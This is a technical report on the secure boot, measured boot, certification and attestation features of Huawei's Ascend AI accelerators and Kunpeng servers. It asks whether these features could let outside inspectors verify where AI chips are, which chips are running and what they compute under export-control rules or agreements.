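# Documented security features of Huawei Ascend accelerators and Kunpeng servers, and what they could report about AI chips

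## Huawei's AI hardware and the vocabulary of hardware trust

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs two families of chips for data centres. Its Ascend processors train and run AI models, while its Kunpeng processors run ordinary server software and often run the servers that the Ascend chips plug into. Both families have security features. Some stop a chip from starting altered software, some isolate the memory a program uses, and some let a remote party verify the chip's identity and which software it started.

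Huawei offers these features mainly to customers who want to protect their data on machines that somebody else runs. The features could also matter for checking rules or agreements about AI chips. Export controls on semiconductors have been a centrepiece of US policy on AI, as the research group Epoch AI notes in an analysis of Huawei's plans. Anyone checking such a rule or agreement would need to know which chips are running, where they are and what they compute. This report examines whether Huawei's hardware, with its existing features, could provide any of this information to someone who does not control it.

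### From the chip to the cluster

An Ascend chip is a neural processing unit (NPU), a processor specialised for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of an AI model's computation. It does the job that Nvidia's graphics processors do in most of the world's AI data centres. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a keynote by Eric Xu as Huawei's rotating chairman, dates the first two chips, the Ascend 310 and the Ascend 910, to 2018 and 2019. The original 910 is often called the 910A to distinguish it from the later 910B and 910C.

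The current generation is the Ascend 950. Huawei uses the same silicon die in two products with different memory. The 950PR suits recommendation systems and the stage at which a language model reads its prompt, while the 950DT suits training and the stage at which the model writes its answer. Both products probably share any security functions built into the die, but Xu's account of them covers only arithmetic, memory and interconnect. In 2025 he planned the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028. Huawei has since brought the 960 forward, with one version due in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

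Chip generations matter because an update cannot add circuits to a chip that a customer already owns. A security feature in the Ascend 950 is therefore not evidence that the 910C, which exists in large numbers, has it too.

Ascend and Nvidia are the two main platforms for AI in China. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 AI accelerators that Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier. That gave Huawei 28% of the market, against 678,000 chips and 34% for Nvidia, according to Reuters figures cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Xu told reporters in September that Ascend had already overtaken Nvidia in China, as reported in 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), though his statement may cover a different period. DIGITIMES (2026) reported the same month that DeepSeek, one of the country's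 best-known AI laboratories, wants to rely on Huawei chips for training its models too.

Huawei sells Ascend chips in cards, servers and clusters under the Atlas name. The largest Atlas products are SuperPoDs (or "supernodes"), groups of cabinets linked fast enough for thousands of chips to work as one computer. The Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, launched in March 2025, holds up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with that chip, according to TechNode. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD holds up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets and takes up 1,000 square metres. Its status in autumn 2026 is a little unclear. Huawei announced at its September conference that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use, but Xu told reporters at the same event that the SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still in testing. The systems already in use presumably contain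 the 950PR. 凤凰网 also describes a cluster of 256,000 cards that is now being deployed and tested. Tracking such a site chip by chip would mean tracking every card separately.

An NPU plugs into a host server, which has its own processor, operating system and drivers. The host sends the NPU work and collects the results. The host's processor is often a Kunpeng, which Huawei designs around the instruction set of the British company Arm. The newest Kunpeng, the 950, was due in early 2026. Xu presented it as the first Kunpeng data-centre processor "with confidential computing capabilities", meaning that it can make a program's memory inaccessible even to the machine's administrator. However, a Huawei white paper dated the day of his speech describes a way to do much the same on existing Arm hardware. Xu most likely meant that the 950 is the first Kunpeng with circuits for the purpose.

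The server board also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that starts before the main processor. It supervises the machine and lets technicians manage it remotely. Huawei's BMC software is called iBMC.

The NPU, the host's processor and the BMC each start their own firmware, the low-level software that initialises a device before any operating system runs. Huawei's *Importance and Value of Trusted Computing*, a page of its Kunpeng documentation, explains why security has to begin at this level. Layers closer to the hardware have more authority, so firmware can restrict what the operating system does, but the operating system cannot restrict the firmware. An attack on a lower layer therefore defeats every defence above it. Someone checking a machine from outside needs good evidence about each chip, because evidence about the Kunpeng processor does not establish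 what firmware the NPU is running, or evidence about the NPU what the BMC has been doing.

### A random number and a signed reply

Most of the vocabulary of hardware trust appears in one exchange. A verifier, the party that wants to check a chip, sends the chip a random number, such as 582914 (real systems use far longer ones). The chip replies with a hash of the firmware it started and a signature over both the number and the hash.

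A hash is a short string of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from a file of any length. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same one. The hash can therefore stand in for the whole firmware. A signature depends on a key pair, two numbers that belong together. The chip keeps the private key to itself; the public key may go to anyone. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. If *n* is the random number, *F* the firmware and *H* the hash function, the chip computes

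*h* = *H*(*F*)

*s* = Sign(private key, *n* ‖ *h*)

where ‖ means that the two values stand one after the other in a single message. The chip sends back *h* and *s*. The verifier already knows *n*, and uses the public key to test whether *s* fits.

The verifier still has to know whose public key it is using. It can learn this from a certificate, which is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular device, signed by someone the verifier already trusts, such as the manufacturer. The verifier also needs a reference value, the expected hash of genuine, approved firmware.

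All of these parts are necessary. Without the random number, the machine's owner could record one good reply and replay it for years. If the signature covered only the random number, the owner could attach any hash to it. Without a certificate, the owner could generate a key pair on a laptop and pass it off as an Ascend chip's. Without a reference value, the verifier would have nothing to compare the hash with.

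The whole procedure is called attestation, or remote attestation when it runs over a network. The chip is the attester, and its signed reply is attestation evidence. Even a perfect reply proves only that a device holding a certified key recently signed a statement that it started firmware with a certain hash. The reply contains no information about the device's location, or about the AI model it is running unless someone has arranged to include that in the signed message. The random number proves only that the signature is fresh. The hash may date from when the chip started, perhaps weeks before, and an attacker may have altered the running software since then.

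The firmware in this example can't be trusted to compute its own hash, because an altered version could report the hash of the original. An earlier piece of code must therefore measure the firmware, a still earlier piece must measure that code, and so on back to a part that nothing else checks. This part is the root of trust. It is fixed when the chip is manufactured, and every later check depends on it being correct. Huawei's Kunpeng processors and BMC chips have a root of trust, according to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*. It uses a root public key and a root key, which Huawei writes into eFuses, on-chip memory that can be written once and never changed. The chip can use the public key to check signatures on firmware. The root key is secret, and a chip can derive its own identity from it by a standard method called DICE.

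A chip can use its root of trust in two ways when it starts. Under secure boot, each stage checks the next stage's signature and runs it only if the signature is valid. Under measured boot, which Huawei also calls trusted boot, the machine records a hash of each stage and runs it regardless. If someone has tampered with the firmware, a chip with only secure boot does not start and sends a remote verifier no explanation, while a chip with only measured boot starts and the verifier finds a hash that does not match. Attestation needs these recorded hashes. Servers usually store them in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip with a standard design. Huawei supports TPMs and also the TCM, a Chinese counterpart.

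The last term is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor whose code and data the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. Attestation lets a remote customer check that a TEE is genuine before trusting it. Huawei describes TEEs in both the Kunpeng host and the Ascend chip of an AI server.

### Whom the features protect

The *Computing Infrastructure Security Technical White Paper* (Huawei, 2025), published on 18 September 2025, gives the fullest account of what these features are for. It describes a customer who sends private data or a valuable model to a cloud provider. The provider can promise not to record anything, but the customer cannot check. The provider might be running an altered program that collects users' requests, and its administrators need privileged access to repair the machines, which is the same access a thief would want. Huawei's approach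 is to keep administrators out of the memory used for the computation and to let the customer verify this by attestation.

In the example, the customer sends the random number and the cloud operator's chip returns a signed reply. If the reply is wrong, the customer doesn't send its data and the operator loses the business. The operator therefore has a strong incentive to make honest attestation work.

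That incentive disappears when an outside inspector takes the customer's place, because the inspector has no data to withhold. The owner of the chips may now want to mislead the inspector. The owner could leave attestation off, or let one chip answer truthfully while the work that interests the inspector runs on another. The owner also has the hardware on site and as much time as they want to tamper with it. Huawei states that its roots of trust protect against chip tampering, and that the Kunpeng processor also has defences against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as power use, and against fault injection, which forces a chip into errors. These statements do not establish how long the protections would hold against a well-funded owner.

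Features that protect customers can hinder an inspector. A trusted execution environment (TEE) that hides a model from the cloud administrator also hides it from everyone else, including the inspector, unless the signed evidence describes what runs inside.

The white paper does touch on outside scrutiny. In a foreword, Sean Yang, Huawei's global cyber security and privacy officer, writes that auditors now have to examine the integrity of computing as well as accounts, and that some national regulators require algorithms, parameters and logs to be traceable. However, the audits he describes are of companies that want to pass them.

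### How much a claim is worth

Claims about Huawei's security features rest on very different kinds of evidence. It helps to keep five grades apart.

| Grade of evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in a white paper | Huawei publicly describes the feature | Which products have it, and how well it works |
| Exposed in a documented interface | Software can call a named function and expect an answer in a set format | How the chip arrives at the answer, and whether the host can change it on the way |
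| Visible in published code | Anyone can read how the steps work | Whether the chips on sale run that code, and what the unpublished parts do |
| Certified by a laboratory | An evaluator has examined a particular version against a written list of security claims | Other versions, and attacks that the list omits |
| Shown in a research prototype | The design can work on at least some hardware | Whether Huawei ships it |

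The grades are not a ranking. A prototype with published measurements may show more about how a mechanism behaves than a certificate does, even if customers cannot buy the prototype.

The white paper belongs to the weakest grade. In the notice at the front, Huawei warns that all or part of the features "may not be within the purchase scope or the usage scope" of a given customer. Unless a contract provides otherwise, Huawei supplies every statement in the document "AS IS", without warranty. The paper includes work from Huawei's research departments as well as its business units, so a feature it describes may not be in a product. Huawei describes the Ascend root of trust and the protected mode of the NPU for "Ascend NPUs" in general, without naming a generation, so a reader cannot tell from those passages whether a given feature is in the 910B or only in the 950.

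The white paper is still good evidence of what Huawei has designed, because a company that sells to banks and governments takes a risk if it claims security features that don't exist, and much of what Huawei describes is standard practice elsewhere in the industry. It is much weaker evidence of which features are enabled in a given rack.

Published code could fill part of the gap. In his 2025 keynote, Xu promised that Huawei would open most of CANN, the software layer through which programs use Ascend chips, by the end of that year, along with a set of development tools and Huawei's own language models. His list did not include the boot firmware, where the checks begin.

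Huawei states that several pieces of boot and management firmware have passed "CC EAL4/5+". CC is the Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories evaluate security products, and EAL4 and EAL5 are the middle levels on its seven-level scale of how thorough the evaluation was. The white paper makes this claim in its section on Ascend, but Huawei makes almost the same claim, with the same component names, on a page about Kunpeng processors. Neither passage includes a certificate number, so it is unclear whether the laboratory examined firmware for both chips or only one. Confirming the claim would require finding the certificate and checking which version of which component it covers.

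China's own official security and reliability evaluation placed the Ascend 950, the newest generation, at Level II in September 2026, DIGITIMES reported. This rating comes from outside Huawei. But a rating for the whole chip does not establish that a laboratory tried to make the chip sign a false statement about itself, which is the test an outside verifier would care about most.

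## Secure boot and signed firmware updates

Secure boot determines which firmware a chip will run. It matters to an outside inspector mainly because it limits who can install new firmware. Any trustworthy reporting function added to chips already in use would have to be firmware that those chips accept. Huawei documents its secure boot checks in detail for Kunpeng processors, but in much less detail for Ascend.

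### How a Kunpeng processor starts

A Kunpeng processor begins with code in its boot ROM, a memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Huawei calls this code BSBC, short for Boot-rom Secure Boot Code. BSBC starts a second loader, BaseBIOS, which starts the UEFI firmware. UEFI is the industry's standard type of firmware for setting up a machine's hardware and handing it over to an operating system. Huawei's *Secure Boot*, a page of the Kunpeng documentation, gives the checks in this order:

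1. BSBC reads Huawei's root public key from the header of the BaseBIOS file, computes the key's hash and compares it with the hash in the chip's eFuses.
2. If the hashes match, BSBC verifies a level-2 certificate and its signature. BaseBIOS runs only if they are valid.
3. BaseBIOS uses the level-2 certificate to check the signatures on the UEFI firmware and other boot firmware.
4. UEFI can check the signatures on option ROMs, which are small programs stored on plug-in cards, and on the operating system's loader.

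It may seem odd that BSBC takes the key from the same file it is about to check. The eFuses make this safe. If *P* is the key in the header and *f* the value in the eFuses, BSBC continues only if

*H*(*P*) = *f*

An attacker could put a different key in the header and sign an altered BaseBIOS with it, but that key's hash would not match the one stored in eFuse memory. Storing a hash instead of the full key also saves space on the chip, because a typical hash needs 256 bits of eFuse memory and a 4,096-bit key would need at least 4,096.

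Manufacturers usually use two levels of keys so that they can lock the root private key away and sign ordinary releases with a level-2 key. If someone steals the level-2 key, the manufacturer can issue another without changing the eFuses. The chips then need a revocation mechanism so that they stop accepting the stolen key.

Huawei (2022) gives more detail in its security target for BaseBIOS 2.0, the document that defines what an evaluation laboratory should examine. BaseBIOS runs inside the chip's hardware security module (HSM), an isolated part of the chip with its own memory and access to the keys. If the next piece of firmware fails its check, BaseBIOS tries a recovery copy, and if that fails too, it stops in a secure state. The firmware files are encrypted as well as signed, so anyone who copies the server's flash memory, including an inspector, can't read what the firmware does.

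Steps 1 to 3 are mandatory. Step 4 is optional and off by default so that the server works with different operating systems. Huawei describes this default as industry practice. With step 4 off, a Kunpeng server rejects altered firmware but will start any compatible operating system, including one with an altered NPU driver.

Turning step 4 on helps protect the owner against intruders, but it gives an inspector little assurance about the owner, because UEFI accepts certificates that the owner imports. The owner could sign an altered operating system and the server would start it. An inspector could rely on step 4 only if someone other than the owner controlled both the setting and the certificates.

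Other security features depend on this chain. Secure boot of the server is a prerequisite for the trusted execution environment, according to the *Secure Boot* page in Huawei's documentation for its TrustZone software.

### The chain that starts in the BMC

The BMC starts first, from its own boot ROM. The ROM uses the root of trust in the BMC's eFuses to check a small security program, and the checks continue layer by layer up to the main processor's BIOS firmware. The server starts its operating system only after the BIOS passes.

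*Certification Report Huawei Server intelligent Baseboard Management Controller iBMC version 3.03.00.21* (Cater, 2022) says that this chain verifies the first-level firmware, the BMC's bootloader and root file system, and the host's BIOS. The BMC and the Kunpeng processor thus each check the host's BIOS, so an attacker who swaps the BIOS file would have to defeat both checks.

Some companies build their own servers around Kunpeng boards and write their own BMC software. Huawei's *Secure Boot Application for Partners' BMC* describes a partner mode for these companies. A hash of the partner's root certificate is signed, presumably by Huawei, and the BMC then accepts firmware that the partner has signed. Such a partner could add a reporting function to its BMCs without asking Huawei to sign each release.

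Secure boot does not protect the BMC from flaws in genuine firmware. The firmware passes the BMC's check and starts, and an attacker can then exploit a flaw in the running program. Such flaws are common across the industry. *Trusted Security Applications Based on openUBMC* (李, 2025) reports 39 BMC vulnerabilities in 2021, well above earlier years, and describes most BMC vulnerabilities as high-risk. The figure is not specific to Huawei's products.

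An article by 李, a hardware security expert at Huawei, describes the security measures in openUBMC, an open-source BMC project based on Huawei's Hi171x management chips. The software automatically restores altered firmware and runs its components in sandboxes, which limit what an attacker can reach after compromising one component. The project also has a process for managing vulnerabilities in its own code and in the outside libraries it uses. None of these measures would repair a flaw in a boot ROM, because nobody can update that code. Huawei would have to work around the flaw in a later boot stage, if it could, or replace the chip.

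### What Huawei documents for Ascend

In its white paper, Huawei says that Ascend NPUs have secure boot, but it does not list the stages or explain whether an owner can turn any of them off. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail, based on work with the Ascend 910A at Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich. According to the paper, the manufacturer embeds a key in the chip's eFuses that nobody can extract. When the chip powers on, an Arm core called the control CPU checks whether the firmware image is signed with the manufacturer's root key. It then boots a minimal version of Linux and sets up the connection to the host, the memory manager and the cores that do the AI computation. The host cannot install unsigned firmware.

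The paper by Dhar and colleagues calls this process measured boot, although a signature check that keeps out altered firmware is secure boot. The chip also seems to measure its firmware, since it uses a firmware hash to derive session keys. The commercial 910A probably has the signature check, because the paper mentions the boot process in its background description of the chip as well as in its own design. The paper is good evidence of how the 910A's boot process works, but its security analysis is informal and its experiments measure how fast language models run, so it is weak evidence of how well that process would resist an attack. It provides no evidence about the 950.

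The owner of at least one Ascend product, the Atlas 200I A2, can burn an eFuse. Huawei's *efuse-tool工具介绍* describes the command-line tool for doing this, using the developer kit as its example. The user updates the driver and firmware, restarts the board, checks whether the "hboot2" field has been burned and, if not, burns it. The tool needs administrator rights and does not work in a virtual machine or container. Huawei warns that burning is irreversible and that the product may not be able to return to its earlier functions.

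Huawei does not explain on that page what "hboot2" controls. The name suggests a boot stage, and the warning would fit a setting that makes a boot check permanent, but it could also fit other settings. The example installs firmware for the 310B, so it does not show that owners can burn eFuses on the 910 series or the 950, the chips that matter most for training AI models.

Huawei also signs the software packages that customers download. Huawei's *Overview* of its Ascend Cert tool lists two functions, checking the signatures on packages and updating certificate revocation lists, which name certificates that their issuer has withdrawn before they expire. An administrator can use the tool to make sure that a package is genuine before installing it. The administrator can also skip this check, so an inspector still has to rely on the check inside the chip.

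The Ascend 950 may support revocation in the chip itself. The *Interface List* for the Atlas 350 card includes a function called `dcmiv2_revoke_device_sec_key`. The name indicates that host software can revoke a security key on the device, but the list does not identify the key.

NVIDIA's *Revoke a Fused PKC Key* describes a similar function for the IGX chip, which supports three public keys for secure boot and accepts firmware signed with any key that has not been revoked. The last key is permanent, so the system can always start. Huawei's function may likewise revoke a firmware-signing key, after which the NPU would refuse every release signed with that key. This seems the more likely reading, because a two-level key system like Kunpeng's needs a way to revoke a level-2 key. But the function might instead revoke a key that the NPU uses to sign evidence about itself, and a host could then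 use it to stop the NPU from producing valid evidence. It is worth asking Huawei which key the function revokes, because revoking firmware-signing keys would help an inspector, while revoking evidence-signing keys would be a serious problem.

### Old firmware with a valid signature

A firmware signature remains valid after the firmware becomes outdated. If Huawei finds a serious flaw in a version it signed three years ago, an owner could still reinstall that version on purpose and exploit the flaw. This is called a rollback.

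The usual defence is a version counter in eFuses. If *v* is the version number of the firmware and *c* the value of the counter, the chip starts the firmware only if

*v* ≥ *c*

Suppose version 7 fixes a flaw in version 6. Once the counter reaches 7, the chip rejects version 6 even though its signature is valid. The owner can't lower the counter, because burning an eFuse is irreversible.

BaseBIOS 2.0 has a version check of this kind, and its security target requires a counter in one-time programmable memory. The check is useful only if someone raises the counter after each important fix. If the counter in the example stayed at 5, the chip would still accept version 6.

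The documents are less clear about whether the boot ROM checks versions. *Certification Report Huawei BSBC 2.0* (Kvassnes, 2022), written for the Dutch certification body TÜV Rheinland Nederland, does not list version checking among BSBC's security features, so the boot ROM might accept an old BaseBIOS. However, the security target for the HSM's management firmware (Huawei, 2023) requires a version counter for updates to BaseBIOS, the second-stage bootloader. Before an update, the management firmware must also verify that a backup image can restore the system, and it cancels the update if the new image fails its signature check.

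Huawei's page on Kunpeng secure boot does not mention rollback, so a customer cannot tell from it whether a particular server has a version counter or whether Huawei raises the counter. For Ascend, neither Huawei's white-paper account of the root of trust nor Dhar and colleagues' description of the firmware check mentions a version counter. Ascend chips may well have one, since they are common, but an inspector should not assume so.

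### Keeping a record with measured boot

Measured boot usually stores its hashes in TPM. Huawei's *Trusted Boot* describes how this works on Kunpeng servers. The TPM has registers that outside software cannot overwrite. Software can only send the TPM a new hash, which the TPM combines with the register's current value. If *r* is the current value and *m* the hash of the next piece of software, the new value is

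*r*′ = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

The register therefore depends on everything measured so far and on the order in which it was measured. Suppose a server measures its BIOS (*m*₁) and then its boot loader (*m*₂), and the register starts at 0. It ends at

*H*( *H*(0 ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂ )

A verifier who knows the expected hashes can calculate the expected register value and compare it with the actual one. If the owner uses an altered boot loader, the server sends the loader's hash to the TPM before the loader runs. The altered loader can add more hashes afterwards, but it can't remove its own. To make the register match the expected value, it would need to find an input that hashes to that value, which is not feasible in practice.

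Kunpeng servers use both methods. The processor's root of trust checks the BIOS signature and measures the BIOS, which then measures the boot loader. Huawei says each stage runs immediately after it is measured, which leaves an attacker little time to swap the code.

Measured boot is useful alongside secure boot because one step of secure boot is optional. With that step off, a Kunpeng server will start an altered boot loader, but measured boot still records its hash. Secure boot's mandatory signature checks protect these measurements by stopping an altered BIOS from running. Without those checks, an altered BIOS could start a different boot loader and send the TPM the hash of a genuine one, because a TPM stores whatever hash it receives.

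Huawei supports the TCM, the TPM's Chinese counterpart, through iBMC. A foreign verifier would need software that can handle the TCM's Chinese cryptographic algorithms, which is a small obstacle.

Huawei states that Ascend servers also work with standard TPMs, which can record how the host started. For the NPU, Huawei describes a separate function that keeps measuring important files, access-control policies and the NPU's running status after start-up.

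### What the laboratories evaluated

Huawei holds Common Criteria certificates for this firmware, as it claims. Laboratories in the Netherlands evaluated all four components. *Certification Report Huawei BaseBIOS 2.0* (Kvassnes, 2023) covers the second-stage loader, and TrustCB's *Certificate* for the HSM management firmware is valid until November 2028.

| Firmware | Level and date | Hardware named | What the evaluation left out or assumed |
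|---|---|---|---|
| BSBC 2.0 | EAL5+, February 2022 | A test chip for communications | No tests of fault injection or side-channel attacks |
| BaseBIOS 2.0 | EAL5+, January 2023 | An unidentified test chip | The hardware stops physical, fault and side-channel attacks |
| HSM 2.0 management firmware | EAL4+, November 2023 | Chips in network devices such as firewalls and routers | Nobody unauthorised can touch the device; the host's BIOS and TEE operating system are trustworthy |
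| iBMC 3.03.00.21 | EAL4+, November 2022 | A TaiShan 200 Pro 2480 server | The server platform supplies the root of trust |

The levels apply to these versions only. TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate* for BaseBIOS v1.5 is at EAL4+, and its *Certificate* for an earlier iBMC version is at EAL2+. The international recognition arrangement requires the governments that signed it to accept each other's certificates only for requirements up to EAL2.

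The plus sign stands for extra requirements. For BSBC, BaseBIOS and the HSM firmware, these include the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria, which considers attackers with great skill and resources. However, the testing of the boot code was quite limited. The evaluators reviewed the source code of BSBC and BaseBIOS, then spent one week testing each, using only logical attacks, which work through software and data. They did not try fault injection or side-channel attacks on BSBC because Huawei does not claim that BSBC resists them. Kvassnes also warns that some key sizes allowed for BaseBIOS are too weak against the strongest attackers.

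The iBMC evaluation included 40 days of testing, again limited to logical attacks. Cater reports that the firmware withstood attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability, a much lower standard. None of the tests found an exploitable vulnerability.

The assumptions are a bigger problem for an inspector than the amount of testing. Huawei added the assumption of a physically secure environment to the HSM firmware's security target in January 2023, while the evaluation was under way. This assumption is reasonable for a company protecting its router from strangers. An AI data centre with guards and locked doors would also meet it, but there the inspector's possible adversary is the owner, who controls access to the building.

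It is also unclear which of these certificates apply to AI chips. The reports on BSBC and BaseBIOS name neither Kunpeng nor Ascend, and the HSM firmware's security target describes network equipment. The iBMC evaluation used a TaiShan server, from Huawei's line of Kunpeng machines. Kunpeng and Ascend probably share much of the boot firmware. Huawei uses the same component names for both, and the BaseBIOS test board loaded a BIOS for a main processor, as a Kunpeng chip does. But each certificate covers only one version, such as B006 of BaseBIOS 2.0. The certificates do not show that the Ascend 910C or 950 runs that version, or that a laboratory tested it on either chip.

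### Who can add a reporting function

Perfect secure boot would prevent an Ascend chip from ever running firmware that Huawei has not signed. An inspector who sent the chip a random number would still learn nothing, because secure boot does not respond to queries or sign statements.

If an international agreement required every NPU to count its hours of operation and report a signed total, an engineer could write the firmware, but neither the chip's owner nor an inspector could install it without Huawei's signature. Huawei could sign the firmware and offer it for chips already in data centres. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides whether the chip can have such a function.

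Dhar and colleagues' prototype suggests that an update could add substantial new functions. They changed the firmware and driver of a 910A, a chip from 2019, so that it locks the host out of parts of its memory and checks the sequence of operations in an AI model, all without new hardware. A counter of operating hours should be simpler to add, although making the count hard to falsify would take more work.

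Once the function is installed, secure boot prevents the owner from replacing it with their own firmware. But secure boot does not force the owner to install the update. The owner can also install it for an inspection and then return to the old version, unless a version counter prevents this, so the inspector would want Huawei to raise the counter with the update. The inspector would also need recent signed evidence of the firmware's hash from each chip to confirm that the update is installed.

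The inspector would also have to find out what the new firmware does, which a valid signature does not show. An independent reviewer could read the source code before Huawei signs the release. 李 lists secure signatures and code cross-auditing among the major gaps in China's security ecosystem. He points to OCP S.A.F.E. as a useful example for China to follow. It is a firmware review programme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware.

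## iTrustee, the trusted execution environment on Kunpeng servers

An inspector who can't install new firmware on an NPU could try running a reporting program on the host server instead. The server's owner could rewrite an ordinary program or fake its output, so its reports would be nearly worthless. iTrustee, Huawei's operating system for a protected part of the Kunpeng processor, is meant to run programs whose memory the owner cannot read or change. It can also sign a statement identifying the program that is running.

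### How a request reaches the secure world

The protected part relies on TrustZone, a feature of Arm's processor design that divides a processor into a normal world and a secure world. Linux and ordinary programs run in the normal world, and iTrustee runs in the secure world. Both worlds share the same cores. A hardware setting called the non-secure bit marks which world a core is running in, and the access controls on memory and peripherals use it to keep Linux out of secure memory. An administrator with full rights in Linux can't bypass these controls.

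According to Huawei's *System Architecture*, a service built on iTrustee consists of a trusted application (TA), which does the sensitive work in the secure world, and a client application, which sends the TA requests from the normal world. Huawei supplies a library, a background process and a kernel driver to connect the two. All three are open source, and customers compile them for their own version of Linux.

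Suppose a TA keeps a count of operating hours and a client asks it for a signed total. Mao and Chang (2025), in *PDRIMA*, describe how Arm processors switch between worlds. With Huawei's components, the request would travel like this:

1. The client gives the library its request and the TA's identifier, and the library passes them to the driver.
2. The driver executes a special instruction, the secure monitor call. The core then runs the secure monitor, a small piece of firmware with more authority than either Linux or iTrustee.
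3. The monitor saves the state of the normal world, changes the non-secure bit and loads the state of the secure world.
4. iTrustee hands the request to the TA, which signs the total.
5. The monitor switches back, and the driver and library return the signed total to the client.

The request and the reply both pass through software the owner controls, so the owner can block or alter the request and throw away the reply. But any change to the signed total would invalidate the signature.

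### What a trusted application can use

iTrustee provides secure storage and cryptographic functions. In June 2024 Huawei added secure storage based on SM algorithms, China's national cryptographic standards, and hardware acceleration for one of them, according to Huawei's *What's New*. The same update let developers encrypt a TA's program file.

A TA can also seal data by encrypting it with a key that depends on the TA's own measured hash. Huawei's *API Overview* explains that only the same, unchanged TA can decrypt it. If the owner replaced the hour counter with an altered version, that version couldn't read the old count. But sealing alone does not stop a rollback. The owner could save a copy of the sealed file at 400 hours and put it back at 900, and the genuine TA would accept it. A trustworthy counter would need further protection, such as a version number in memory that the owner cannot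 reset.

The administrator sets the amount of secure memory in the server's BIOS. A Kunpeng server can reserve up to 512 GB, while phones typically reserve a small fixed amount, such as 128 MB, according to Huawei's *Secure Memory Configuration*. Reserving the full 512 GB requires iTrustee 1.6.2 and BIOS 7.12 or later, according to Huawei's *Secure Memory Specifications*. Huawei's white-paper page *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing TrustZone Kit* gives a limit of 128 GB, which is probably an older figure. A reporting program would need very little secure memory. Huawei tells developers to reserve at least 128 MB for a TA's working memory, because one TA can run up to 256 threads at once.

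Huawei also suggests using the kit for jobs that a TPM or hardware security module usually does. Reporting is such a job, since it mostly involves protecting a key and signing short statements.

### An option at purchase

Many Kunpeng servers cannot use iTrustee. Standard models lack the full TrustZone kit, which includes iTrustee and matching versions of the BIOS and iBMC firmware, according to Huawei's *Introduction* to the product. The buyer has to choose a configuration with the TEE, and Huawei then installs the kit at the factory. Huawei's test procedure in *Secure Memory Configuration of the BIOS* also requires an activated TrustZone licence.

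Even on a server with the kit, the TEE is off by default because it is incompatible with some other features. Huawei's *Configuring the Server*, written for software that runs on the Kunpeng 920, instructs the administrator to turn off a memory setting and a processor setting called SMT2 before enabling the TEE. Turning them off may reduce performance somewhat.

An inspector therefore can't assume that the host of an Ascend cluster has a working TEE. An agreement that relied on iTrustee would have to require the kit in new servers and require owners to keep the TEE on. For servers without the kit, it would need another method or a retrofit from Huawei.

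### Who may install a trusted application

iTrustee loads a TA only if it has a valid developer certificate. To get one, a developer signs an agreement with Huawei, including a disclaimer, and Huawei then carries out an internal "service audit" and a technical review, according to Huawei's *TA Certificate Management*. An inspectorate that wanted to run its own TA would have to go through the same process.

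The developer generates a key pair and keeps the private key. According to Huawei's *Applying for a TA Developer Certificate in a Debugging Environment*, Huawei sends back a certificate for one TA, identified by a name and a unique number, and a signed file that sets the resources the TA may use. The developer then builds and signs the TA without Huawei's involvement. Huawei apparently does not have to approve each new version, so an inspectorate could fix a bug in its TA without asking Huawei. Outside developers have much less freedom with NPU firmware, because Huawei must sign every release.

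Cloud companies found this process too slow because some of them create TAs on demand. Since version 1.2.0, iTrustee has therefore let customers import their own certificate, called a level-2 certificate, and sign TAs themselves. In one of Huawei's acceptance tests, a TA signed under an unknown certificate fails to load, then runs after the tester imports the certificate.

Huawei still controls who can do this, because the import tool contains a privileged TA that needs a certificate from Huawei. The customer must also sign a disclaimer first.

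According to Huawei's *TA Level-2 Certificate Import*, iTrustee stops accepting ordinary TAs with certificates from Huawei once a customer has imported a level-2 certificate. An owner with access to the import tool could therefore disable the inspectorate's program by importing a certificate, and could truthfully say that its cloud business required it.

Huawei can avoid this by marking a TA as a system TA, which keeps working after an import. An inspectorate would want that status for its program, and only Huawei can grant it. Huawei could also withdraw the program later, because iTrustee 1.3.0 and later versions accept lists of revoked developer certificates.

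A third party could add a reporting program to a suitable Kunpeng server, but only with Huawei's agreement and the owner's cooperation. Huawei's newer confidential virtual machines, which use the same secure world, do not require Huawei to approve each application.

### How iTrustee attests a program

The inspector also has to know that the server is running the genuine program. iTrustee's remote attestation is for this purpose, and Huawei's documentation requires version 1.3.2 or later. Huawei's *Remote Attestation of TAs* describes these steps:

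1. The verifier sends a challenge to a client on the server. It includes the identifier of the TA to check.
2. The client passes the challenge to the quoting TA, a privileged TA that handles attestation.
3. The quoting TA asks iTrustee to measure the target TA. iTrustee measures it while it is running, without the target's help or knowledge.
4. The quoting TA puts the result in a report, signs the report with an attestation key (AK) and returns it through the client.
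5. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurement with a reference value.

Two keys are involved. The attestation identity key (AIK) belongs to the processor, whose hardware protects it so that only iTrustee can use it. iTrustee generates the AK itself and signs the AK's public half with the AIK. If *n* is the verifier's random number, *u* the TA's identifier and *m* the measurement, the server produces in essence

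*c* = Sign(AIK, public AK)

*s* = Sign(AK, *n* ‖ *u* ‖ *m*)

The verifier uses the AIK's certificate to check *c*, then the AK to check *s*. If both are valid, they link the measurement to a Kunpeng processor with a certified key. The AIK signs only the AK, so it does not have to sign every report.

Huawei's development kit calculates the reference value when the developer builds the TA. The kit is open source, so an inspector with the TA's source code could repeat the build and should get the same value without having to trust the owner.

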